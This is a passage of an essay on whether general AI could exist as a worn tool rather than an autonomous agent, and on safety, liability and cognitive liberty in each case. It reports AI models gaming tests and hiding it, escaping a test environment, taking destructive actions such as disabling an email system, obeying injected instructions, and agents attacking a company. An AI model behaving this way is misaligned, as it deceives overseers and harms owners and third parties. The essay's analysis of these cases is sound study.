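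*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a newer version of the argument, that AI becomes more driven and behaves more like an agent as developers train it to be more effective. Its examples of behavior nobody had asked for include OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results and, according to some users, hid the cheating.

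These cases weaken the assumption that a developer can always choose between a tool and an agent at the end of development, because a habit of getting past obstacles may remain after someone removes the harness. But the models had learned from tasks with a clear measure of success, where persistence usually helps a model succeed, so the cases don't show that every way of producing intelligence would create this habit.

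### Choosing what to learn

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful. A program learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to collect and how to use its computation, and Branwen counts these choices as actions.

Suppose a program has to find which of 1,024 temperatures, listed in order, is the melting point of a new material. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can start in the middle and halve the range every time, so it needs only 10 tests (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If someone fixes all the tests in advance, the tests have to cover all 1,023 boundaries between neighbouring temperatures to be sure of finding the melting point.

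Real gains are usually smaller. Branwen says an experiment that adapts to its early results can gain 50 per cent or more over one that divides its effort evenly. He also includes choices within a single neural network calculation, such as attention, which lets the network concentrate on the most relevant parts of its input.

Attention takes place inside the model and affects nothing else, so the glasses can use as much of it as the server. The melting tests require someone to heat the material, but a technician could do that. The program chooses a temperature, she runs the test and types in the result, and the program chooses the next temperature. It still needs only 10 tests. Karnofsky had this in mind when he said that a tool could recommend further data for its user to collect. The program gets nearly all the benefit of choosing its data without being able to heat anything itself. If it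 needed a million tests, though, it would have to wait for her a million times, so a program that controlled the furnace would learn far more in a year.

Branwen also gives what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools:

1. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and it is then a tool.
2. Where other actions don't help, the agent can therefore perform as well as the tool.
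3. Where they do help, it can perform better.
4. An agent can therefore always match or exceed a tool.

He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. "Better" here means better at the task, and doesn't count any harm done when an agent does something its owner didn't want.

Even if the proof works, it does not show that intelligence requires agency, and its first premise suggests the opposite. If an agent can become a tool by only communicating, then a tool can have all of that agent's intelligence. Its developers may have needed an agent to create it, for instance by letting the agent run its own experiments for a year, but they could then put the finished model into a pair of glasses. Such a tool might be less reassuring than a route planner, since it would have learned to act and might have kept some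 of those habits, but it would still be a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence cannot exist in a tool.

### A tool that recommends itself

Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* starts with a tool and argues that it would not remain one for long. He calls it "a somewhat weaker argument" than a related one about other kinds of AI. It has four steps:

1. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources she has.
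2. The best plan will make good use of her most effective resources.
3. One of them is the tool itself, which is intelligent and could improve itself.
4. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

A mild version of this is plausible. The woman asks her glasses how to find a conference venue, and they reply that they could handle it if she gave them access to her email. That may well be the best plan, and if she agrees, she turns the glasses from a tool into an agent.

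A route planner will never suggest that it become an agent, because it compares only roads. The argument therefore applies only to tools general enough to count themselves among the available resources. Armstrong adds that the plan need not explicitly include making the tool an agent. A complicated plan might do so as a side effect, or it might arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which he regards as an indirect way of becoming an agent. The driver who has taken the top route every day for two years has come to follow a tool's advice in a similar way, though no plan arranged it.

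One commenter objected that a tool asked to make a million paperclips and stop would not create an agent that wants paperclips forever, because that agent wouldn't stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" only limits how long the tool runs, and carrying out its plan may still create an agent. Both points seem right. What happens after the tool stops depends on the plan and on whoever carries it out.

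The argument falls short of a proof because someone has to accept the plan, and the woman can refuse what the glasses propose. Armstrong suggests that a tool might mislead people about its plan, but that requires a tool that prefers to have its plan carried out, and Karnofsky was describing one without such preferences. The argument still gives reason to expect that a tool will keep proposing good plans. Another commenter asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Anyone deciding which permissions to give a pair of glasses now faces that question in practice.

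### Intelligence from prediction

Language models are the main evidence that a machine can acquire general ability without acting. A base model learns only from text that people have written and collected, so it doesn't choose its data or find out what happens when someone follows its advice. Yet models trained mostly in this way could soon translate, write code and explain the law. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* includes a comment from one contributor who found this surprising, having expected so much general capability to require agency.

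The computer scientist Boaz Barak based a reply to Branwen on this. He argues that the two kinds of system will specialize, because training a model to predict fixed data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. He doesn't deny that agents are useful or that people will build them. He compared the trained model to a forklift, and estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into building the forklift, which a light "adapter" then made into a chatbot.

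That percentage describes an older model. Developers have since trained models much more on long tasks, where the models do learn from the results of their actions, so the adapter is no longer so light. Another answer, from Branwen, is that prediction itself can produce something like an agent. People write a lot of text while trying to achieve things, and a model that predicts such text well can imitate someone with a goal. He thought the danger was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could do this. A harness uses the same ability when it prompts a model for the next step in booking a venue.

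*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that might account for the data. Another would answer questions by weighing those theories, and would give probabilities to show how uncertain each answer was. Unlike a chatbot, Scientist AI would make predictions without learning to please people or write as they do. Bengio set up a nonprofit, LawZero, in the same year to develop the idea.

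The paper proposes a design but doesn't report a finished system, so it cannot show that Scientist AI would be as capable as an agent. Scientist AI would also face the problem of the melting tests, since it would need people or another machine to run its experiments. But the design does make the disagreement more precise, because someone who thinks general intelligence requires an agent has to say which part of the design would fail or which part is actually an agent. The most likely candidate is the part that builds theories, because finding good theories is at least as hard as solving a Rubik's Cube. If that part's search stays inside the computer and scores theories only by how well they explain the data, it has a goal, but that goal gives it no reason to influence the person who reads the answer.

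### Twenty minutes of review

Competition could remove people from AI decision-making even if intelligence doesn't require their removal. According to this argument, a system that waits for a person is slower than one that doesn't, customers and armies prefer the faster system, and agents will therefore replace tools. Branwen supports the argument with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process speeds up when one part does.

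Take a task that lasts 100 minutes, of which a machine works for 80 and a person spends 20 reviewing the result. If the machine becomes *s* times faster, the total in minutes is:

80/*s* + 20

A machine ten times faster finishes its part in 8 minutes, so the task takes 28 minutes. No machine can get the total below 20 minutes, because the rest of the task takes that long.

| Machine's speed | Total time | Person's share of it | Gain in speed from dropping the review |
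|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 minutes | 20% | 1.25 times |
| 10 times faster | 28 minutes | 71% | 3.5 times |
| 100 times faster | 20.8 minutes | 96% | 26 times |

The last column shows why the pressure to drop the review grows as the machine gets faster. At first, a company that drops it gets its results a little sooner. Once the machine is 100 times faster, dropping the review makes the whole process 26 times faster, even though the reviewer works at the same speed as before. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the trading more than twice as fast, and a competitor without that person will trade first.

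Trading is an extreme case, because a delay of a fraction of a second can decide who profits. Many businesses care more about how many tasks they finish in a day. If one reviewer can check three tasks an hour, ten can check thirty, so a company can keep human review by hiring more reviewers, if it can find them. Branwen mentions that the US Air Force has had great difficulty hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones. Human review may also not be the slowest step. If hotels don't answer email until morning, the program's owner can spend 20 minutes reviewing a booking at breakfast and hardly delay it.

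Amdahl's law also leaves out the time a review saves by catching errors. Suppose 10 per cent of the machine's results contain an error that takes 300 minutes to fix. Without review, errors add an average of 30 minutes per task, so a 20-minute review that catches every error saves time. If the error rate falls to 5 per cent, errors add only 15 minutes on average, and the review takes more time than it saves. The same is true at the original error rate if the reviewer catches only half the errors, and people checking AI often miss more than half. A better machine therefore makes review less valuable and slower relative to the machine's work, without anyone deciding that people should have less control.

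The calculation changes when an error is irreversible or harms somebody else. A company may save money by dropping a review that its customers would want it to keep. Competition can explain this choice, but the law could still require the review.

### Chess teams and research agents

Chess has already gone through this change. In "advanced chess", each player is a person working with a computer. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, the program took over most of the playing. The person no longer had to be a grandmaster, but still contributed a great deal by choosing among several moves that the program suggested. The woman uses her glasses in roughly the same way when they offer her more than one option.

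The programs kept improving, and around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes that the opposing program exploited, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly before the game, by preparing openings for their program to play. For several years a person and a program together played better than the program alone, but after that they mostly did not. A person helps only if she corrects the program more often than she spoils its moves, and there are fewer corrections to make as the program improves. The same pattern appeared across tasks in the pooled experiments on people and AI.

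However, people are easy to take out of chess because its rules never change, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and a program can play itself millions of times to learn which moves work. Choosing a conference venue is different, because the AI's owner may not know that she cares about having a lift until she sees a hall without one. Even a program that was superhuman at searching would still depend on her to discover that preference.

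Recent reports from AI research suggest that people are still useful in less tidy work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its aim of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI took these measurements itself. People were available to help, so the figure doesn't show how many of those tasks the agents would have failed alone. Judging by chess, the share needing intervention could fall quickly. People may keep setting priorities for longer, because that is more a decision about what they want done than a skill at which a machine can beat them.

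### General intelligence without one separate agent

The arguments so far concern a single system. General intelligence might also belong to an arrangement of many parts, much as a company can do things that none of its employees could do alone.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagined a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited job such as translating, designing a circuit or checking a proof. One service develops new ones, so the collection can learn to do anything people ask. It would be as general as any AGI, but no part would need broad goals or need to act over a long period. The woman's glasses could use all of these services without any of them being an agent with plans for her.

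Jobs that need a lot of coordination pose a difficulty. If a customer asks for a service that runs a company for a year, something has to decide which other services to use and what to do when they disagree. That coordinator looks very much like a separate agent. Drexler's collection of services shows that general ability can exist without such an agent, but customers could still create one by asking for such a service.

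*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2025), describes how AGI might first appear as a patchwork of agents with different skills that can hand tasks to one another. The group would have general intelligence even though none of its members did. It could be just as separate from people as a single machine would be.

In *GPT is all you need*, Zhang (2025) proposes a "Hybrid AGI", a general intelligence made up of people and AI systems that continuously adapt to each other. Hybrid intelligence usually means cooperation on particular tasks, but Zhang presents this partnership as a final form of AGI rather than a stage on the way to autonomous machines. People would supply ethical judgement and much of the sensing. For example, someone could describe how a fabric feels or what a room smells like, so the AI wouldn't need a robotic hand or an artificial nose. Zhang says much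 of this is speculative and there is little evidence for it yet.

If a person combined with an AI counts as AGI, then AGI is too easy to achieve. A woman with a pencil has general intelligence, but she had it before she picked up the pencil. Any combination that includes her will pass a test of general intelligence, however little the other part contributes. Morris and colleagues' table lists human-in-the-loop computing, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks through a website, as "General Non-AI". Such a system is general because of the people in it, so it isn't classed as AI.

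It is trivially true that the wearer and her glasses could together be a general intelligence. This is easily confused with the claim that the component in the glasses could itself have the abilities of an AGI while she directed it, which would be remarkable. To tell the two claims apart, an evaluator would test the component without her help, for instance with the battery that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. In an intermediate case, the pair can do things that neither could do alone. That would be a real achievement, but "AGI" seems the wrong word for it if the AI would be helpless at half the tasks without her.

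Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that wearers may become parts of a much larger system. Her argument has four premises:

1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent", which means either superintelligent or a "savant", far better than people at some things and much worse at others.
2. One or more of these systems becomes a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet and its leading apps and search engines.
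3. People become nodes in it by connecting through implants, wearable computers or ordinary phones, so that they both send information to it and receive information from it.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

Schneider considers the first premise already true, since chatbots are savants that write ten pages in seconds but also make up facts. She doubts that they will ever become AGI in the strict sense of matching a normal person's abilities, because a developer would have to reduce their strengths. She also thinks the third premise is true, and that the second is likely to become true within five to ten years if it isn't already.

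The fourth premise is the most doubtful. The woman's glasses send what she sees to a company's servers, and she acts on what comes back. But she also exchanges information with her bank, and few people would say that she is part of the bank. Critics of the extended mind made this point about Otto's notebook, and it applies equally to a mind that supposedly extends over her. To include her, Schneider's global brain would need to depend more closely on its human nodes, perhaps as a committee depends on its members' votes.

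If such a brain existed, Schneider says, it could develop goals and behave like an agent. General intelligence and agency would then go together, as Omohundro expected, but the agent would not be separate from the people wearing its devices, because they would be among its parts. Being part of it would hardly give them control of it. A woman could wear her glasses every day and make her own decisions about streets and wine, while being one of a billion sources of data for a system whose goals she didn't know.

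### AGI in a pair of glasses

Defining AGI as a system that acts by itself settles the question only by stipulation. Yudkowsky's argument supports a more substantial claim, that a general intelligence must be able to pursue a goal through many steps of its own calculation. None of the arguments shows that those steps must include sending emails or spending money, or that the system couldn't finish by reading its answer to a wearer. A worn AGI therefore seems possible, at least if "AGI" refers to what the system can do.

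Separate agents with the same ability are nevertheless very likely, because people want things done while they sleep and waiting for approval slows the work down. A company that had a model good enough to make AGI glasses could run the same model in an agent harness that afternoon. Even if it didn't, customers might connect the model to their own email and bank accounts, as people already do with ordinary models. The woman might then be wearing an AGI that did nothing without her, while other copies of it in the same city booked the venues autonomously.

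## Safety and responsibility in the two cases

An AGI that only talks to its wearer has its own dangers, because it influences the person who is supposed to control it. It may still seem much safer than a copy on a server that books venues on its own. The usual fear is that the autonomous copy might pursue a goal nobody intended and do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

### What can go wrong

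Agents already do things that nobody intended. In one experiment by Shapira and colleagues, someone other than the owner asked an agent to protect a secret in an email. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it disabled the owner's whole email system without the owner's knowledge and without properly checking that the secret was gone.

The woman's glasses can't disable anything as long as they only talk, but they could still change what she wants or serve their maker's interests. They could also work exactly as intended for a wearer who means harm. A stalker could ask them who the stranger on the platform is and where she lives. Having a human in the loop doesn't protect the stranger in that case, because the human is the one trying to find her.

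All of these dangers can occur in both cases:

| Danger | Glasses | Server program |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues an unintended goal | They learn that worrying her keeps her talking | It meets the price limit by booking a hall with no lift |
| It changes what the person wants | They mention a gym until she wants to join | Its reports praise cheap halls until she stops caring about location |
| It serves its maker | They recommend a sponsor's wine | It favours hotels that pay its developer a commission |
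| It serves a malicious person | They identify a stranger for a stalker | It sends fraudulent invoices to a thousand hotels |
| An outsider takes it over | A poster contains instructions that the camera picks up | A hotel's email contains instructions |

The last danger arises because language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from text they are only supposed to read. In another experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an outsider got an agent to store a link to a "constitution" that the outsider could edit at any time. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked.

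The owner of an autonomous agent will often notice when it goes wrong, but the wearer of an AI system may not, because the system can change what she wants. If an agent makes a booking overnight, its owner's wishes are the same in the morning, so she can compare the booking with what she wanted. A woman whose AI glasses have talked her into joining a gym may feel that she got exactly what she wanted.

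Small effects on each wearer can also add up. Suppose a million people hear ten suggestions a day, and a sponsor's influence changes one choice in a hundred:

1,000,000 × 10 × 0.01 = 100,000 changed choices a day

Any one wearer would have little harm to report. An autonomous program on a server can do more damage in one night than a worn device can, and its owner can copy it, but a bank or hotel is likely to notice a thousand fraudulent invoices.

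### Merging as a safety strategy

Elon Musk has proposed dealing with the danger from separate agents by making AI part of people. He set out the argument in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 2017 essay about his brain-implant company. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than people, and nobody is going to stop its development.
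2. The more separate AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them.
3. How closely a person and an AI can integrate depends on how fast they communicate. People are especially slow at output, since someone using a phone has only two thumbs.
4. A fast enough implant would make AI another layer of the mind. It would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, which is involved in emotions and drives.
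5. If billions of people had this layer, they would make decisions about the future collectively, and no single person or AI could easily dominate the rest.

Musk said the plan would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". He said the alternative was that people would become something like house cats, which he considered a good outcome by comparison. In a later talk quoted by Verdict, he said that people would be left behind even if AI was benign, but that a fast enough implant would let them "go along for the ride". He also wanted to keep intelligence from becoming a monopoly, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. In 2017, he thought people without disabilities might be able to use such implants in 8 to 10 years, but in late 2026 the implants are still only for patients.

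The philosopher Nick Bostrom criticized brain implants in *Superintelligence* (2014), though as a route to superintelligence and not as a safety strategy. *SRG 4*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lists his main objections. Surgery carries serious health risks. The brain's existing channels are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. People couldn't simply download ideas from one another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

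Bostrom pointed out that the retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and that more data would not help unless the parts of the brain that interpret it were also faster. Upgrading those parts would mean replacing most of the brain with a machine that could do its work. Such a machine would be an AGI and would not need to be implanted in a person.

Musk could answer that his main complaint was about output, which is much slower. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so someone who types 40 words a minute supplies only about 4 bits per second. But typing is often not the slowest step. If the woman thinks about a reply for ten seconds and types it in five, an implant that made typing instantaneous would cut the total from 15 seconds to 10, making her 1.5 times faster. An AI that worked thousands of times faster than she did would still spend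 nearly all its time waiting for her. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis drew a bleaker conclusion from this gap, arguing that the biological part of a merged mind would be insignificant beside the electronic part and that the result would hardly differ from a pure AGI.

Faster communication would not necessarily make the AI's goals match the user's either. Musk's comparison with the brain is not very reassuring, because the cortex often overrules the limbic system, as when a man on a diet refuses the cake he craves. If an AI had the same relationship to his cortex, it might overrule his considered plans just as routinely, and he might experience this as self-discipline. Musk wanted an AI layer that "feels like it's part of you", but people can feel that they started a movement when a machine triggered it. Wait But Why itself warns that someone who hacked an implant might change a person's thoughts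 or vote without the person knowing.

Musk's claim that billions of people would balance one another is an argument for distributing AI widely, and it would apply equally to glasses or to personal agents on servers. It would not hold if one company made all the implants, since a single bad update could affect everyone at once. People who merged with AI would also still have to deal with any separate agents that others built.

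Later discussion has done little to fill these gaps. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* collects arguments on both sides but reports that a search for a satisfactory written case in favour found none. A commenter on *Brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI* objected that "merging" is poorly defined, and that it would be bad to give an AI with the wrong goals access to a person's neural activity. An AI that can manipulate someone through text would probably do so more effectively if it could also read her reactions in her brain. Supporters can reply that an implant might help her notice manipulation, for instance by alerting her when a conversation was exploiting her fears. The benefit would depend on who received the signals, because an advertiser could use them too.

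Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that biological enhancement would not let people keep up with machines, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science and so bring superintelligence sooner. He still thought it would probably be better to enhance people first. The same could be true of implants, but their value would then come from making engineers wiser, not from merging anyone with AI.

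### Regulating the person and the AI together

In their position paper *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) start from AI that people already use and argue that outside constraints alone cannot make AI safe. In their view, the person and the AI together are the system that needs to be safe, and each should keep the other in check. They call this "cognitive co-regulation".

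Their main reason is that AI can influence a person before she has a decision to review. They draw on the idea of "System 0", a layer of processing that filters and arranges information before a person thinks about it. For example, if the glasses mention only one of twelve cafés, the woman never considers the other eleven.

Gutoreva and colleagues assign the person goals, values and judgement in context, and assign the AI large-scale pattern-finding and the exploration of alternatives. They worry about delegation without any structure, in which the AI gradually takes over evaluation as well. They don't object to people giving up some skills, as people did when they adopted writing and calculators. They want designers to show where information came from, communicate uncertainty, make it easy to compare sources, and prompt people to verify an answer when the stakes are high.

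The paper describes the dangers of the glasses well but is less clear about how to measure success. It proposes measuring the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's, which is how much knowing one tells an observer about the other. Suppose the woman wearing the glasses chooses left or right equally often, and her choice always matches the AI's suggestion. The mutual information is then one bit per decision, the most possible, whether she obeys the glasses or they have learned to predict where she wants to go, because mutual information is the same in both directions. The paper also proposes comparing her conclusions with the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, which would be more useful if the experimenter included some bad suggestions.

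The case for co-regulation is much weaker for agents that no one wears. Co-regulation assumes continuous influence in both directions, but there is none in either direction while the server program's owner is asleep. Outside constraints protect her during the night, such as a prepaid card or a rule that the program must wait for approval, and the paper considers this kind of constraint inadequate. Co-regulation becomes relevant at breakfast, when she reads the report and decides what to ask for next.

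Gutoreva and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their limitations section, where they say that claims developed mainly for conversational models may not apply to agents that work over long periods. Yet earlier in the paper they use such agents to support their case, arguing that long, multi-step tasks disrupt a supervisor's relationship with the system and so require a shift to co-regulation. But if supervision fails because the person is absent, co-regulation, in which two partners adjust to each other, doesn't replace it. Gutoreva and colleagues also say that nobody has directly validated the framework or empirically tested System 0.

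The paper also leaves out other people. A woman and her AI could co-regulate well, keeping each other's reasoning in order, while planning to cheat a hotel, and the hotel would still need protection from both of them. The paper's proposals are good additions to outside control, especially for worn systems, but the paper does not show that they can replace outside control. Several of the proposals, such as making the AI display its sources, are constraints that a developer would put on the AI.

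### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the server program books two halls for the same night and one of the hotels sues. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator may be able to predict it. It would then be unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

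It seems that someone can be responsible for a mistake without having predicted that particular mistake. The program's owner did not know that it would book those two halls, but she could have known that it might make a bad booking. Similarly, people expect a dog's owner to keep it on a lead even though she cannot predict whom it will bite. The law can also make someone pay without blaming her, as when an employer has to compensate a customer for an employee's mistake. The hotel can therefore be compensated even if nobody did anything blameworthy.

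It may still be hard to decide who is responsible. Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be at fault for the disabled email system: the outsider who made the request, the agent itself, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the harness, and the company that trained the model. They note that psychology, philosophy and law may each give a different answer, and they leave the question open.

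Legal scholars have proposed two ways to hold developers liable. Under product liability, a developer pays for harm that results from a defective design. Under unjust enrichment, a court takes away profits that a company made unfairly at other people's expense. Unjust enrichment suits the sponsored wine example because a diner who paid three dollars more than she otherwise would have is unlikely to sue, but the company may have made millions from diners like her.

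California's AB 316, passed in 2025, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not determine which of them is liable, and they can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much of the fault belongs to somebody else.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although no person had chosen the attack. Officials asked OpenAI for an explanation, and Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. A company under investigation has to account for what happened, but the investigation does not establish that it is legally liable.

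### The person nearest the machine

With a worn system, it may be too easy to blame the wearer. If the glasses indicate that it is safe to cross and the woman steps in front of a bicycle, their maker can say that she made the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described how this happens with automated systems in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with limited control over the system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

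One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. The pilots made serious mistakes, and Elish's argument is compatible with that. But blaming them leaves out how the automation had affected their skills and then returned control to them when the speed readings had failed. An inquiry that settles on "pilot error" can end before anyone asks why competent people made those mistakes.

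A wearer is in a similar position whenever a company relies on a veto she is unlikely to use. People accept many wrong answers from AI, especially under time pressure, and a manufacturer that knows this should not rely on her to catch its device's errors. The server program's owner could end up in the same position. If the program asks her to approve 200 steps in quick succession, her approval of the double booking will be in the log, although she may have had only two seconds to look at it.

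A sensible way to divide responsibility is to ask what the wearer could have noticed:

- If the glasses send her down a street with a visible barrier and she climbs over it, she is mostly responsible for her fall.
- If they misread the label on a medicine and give the wrong dose, their maker bears much more of the responsibility, particularly if it advertised them for reading labels.
- If they conceal that a recommendation is an advertisement, the company that arranged this is responsible for the deception, even though she chose the wine.

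Knowing very little doesn't by itself excuse the wearer. If she gives a friend's child medicine and relies entirely on the voice in her glasses, which she knows makes mistakes, she is responsible for relying on it. Her employer would share the blame if it had told her to follow the glasses and penalized her for taking time to check.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The maker of the glasses might make the opposite argument, that the AI is part of the wearer and its mistakes are therefore hers. This is no more convincing, because a company that designs, trains and updates a product keeps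 a great deal of control over it, even if it has become part of someone's mind.

### If someone tampers with the glasses

Whether a device is part of its wearer also affects how serious it is to damage it. J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos argue in *Is Having Your Computer Compromised a Personal Assault?* (2016) that if the extended mind thesis is right, the law should widen its definition of personal assault to include intentional harm to devices that people have properly integrated into their thinking. On this view, erasing Otto's notebook would be an attack on his memory, much like giving him a drug that caused amnesia.

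The woman can restore her calendar from a backup in five minutes, which makes the harm smaller but doesn't rule out assault, since hitting someone is assault even though bruises heal. The proposal is harder to reconcile with the idea that integration comes in degrees, because a court must either convict the defendant of assault or acquit him. The court would also need evidence of how the victim used her device, so two people who broke identical glasses might face different charges.

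The law can protect a device without deciding whether it is part of a mind. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest, because phones hold so much private information. A legislature could likewise increase the penalty for tampering with devices that people depend on. This would address much of what worries Carter and Palermos.

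Implants raise less doubt, because changing the current that an implant delivers to the brain acts directly on the patient's body and can injure her whether or not the implant is part of her mind. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* discusses "brainjacking", in which an attacker alters this current or steals the data the implant records. The essay recommends that every software update leave a record that others can audit, and that doctors be able to restore an earlier version.

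### Whether restricting a device restricts thought

If damaging a device can be an attack on someone's thinking, restricting the device might also interfere with their thinking. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue that restrictions on AI can infringe cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own mental processes without interference. They focus mainly on people who do their thinking in long conversations with a chatbot, including some neurodivergent people who find this easier than talking to a person. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many objected, and Bye and Kuhlmann say that others treated their objections as evidence of unhealthy dependence rather than as reports of a loss.

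Bye and Kuhlmann argue that anyone who disrupts a chatbot's support for a person's thinking should have a justification proportionate to what the person loses, even if the chatbot isn't literally part of that person's mind. They say institutions should also explain what they are doing and give users a way to contest it. They object to treating everyone who has a close relationship with an AI as confused, but they do not dispute that some chatbots have caused serious harm or that companies profit from emotional attachment.

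They see this assumption in recent laws. California and New York passed laws on AI companions in 2025, and China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann report that major platforms responded to the Chinese rules by removing companion features, which cut off millions of users. The American laws are milder. New York's mostly requires companion services to remind people that they are not talking to a human and to respond to signs that a user may be suicidal. A reminder may be irritating or patronizing, but it interferes with a person's thinking much less than taking the service away.

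Cognitive liberty can also count in favour of restrictions. If a company secretly uses the glasses to try to change what the woman wants, it is interfering with her thinking, and a ban would protect her. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* mentions a similar worry about implants that nudge patients towards goals their designers chose, which some ethicists call "techno-paternalism". A right to mental self-determination therefore can't settle whether a rule is justified until we know whether the device was helping the wearer pursue her own aims or replacing them. Bye and Kuhlmann say that researchers have no settled method for telling these apart, and that the user often has the best evidence. That is true of many losses she would notice, but she can't report influence that she doesn't detect.

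Leaving people free to use a system is also different from obliging a company to keep providing it. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) limits the state's power to restrict the lawful private use of computers. The Act bases this limit on property and free expression, not on cognitive liberty, and it gives nobody a claim against a company that shuts down a model. A woman who could run the model on her own computer would be much better protected against losing it than one whose glasses depended on a company's servers.

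The argument from cognitive liberty also applies much less to the server program. A rule that it may not pay a deposit without approval limits what it can do with its owner's money and to other people. The rule might be inconvenient or bad for business, but it hardly interferes with her thinking. The same is true of rules about the messages the glasses send. A government can therefore respect cognitive liberty and still be stricter about what an AI does to other people than about how its user thinks with it, even when the same device does both.
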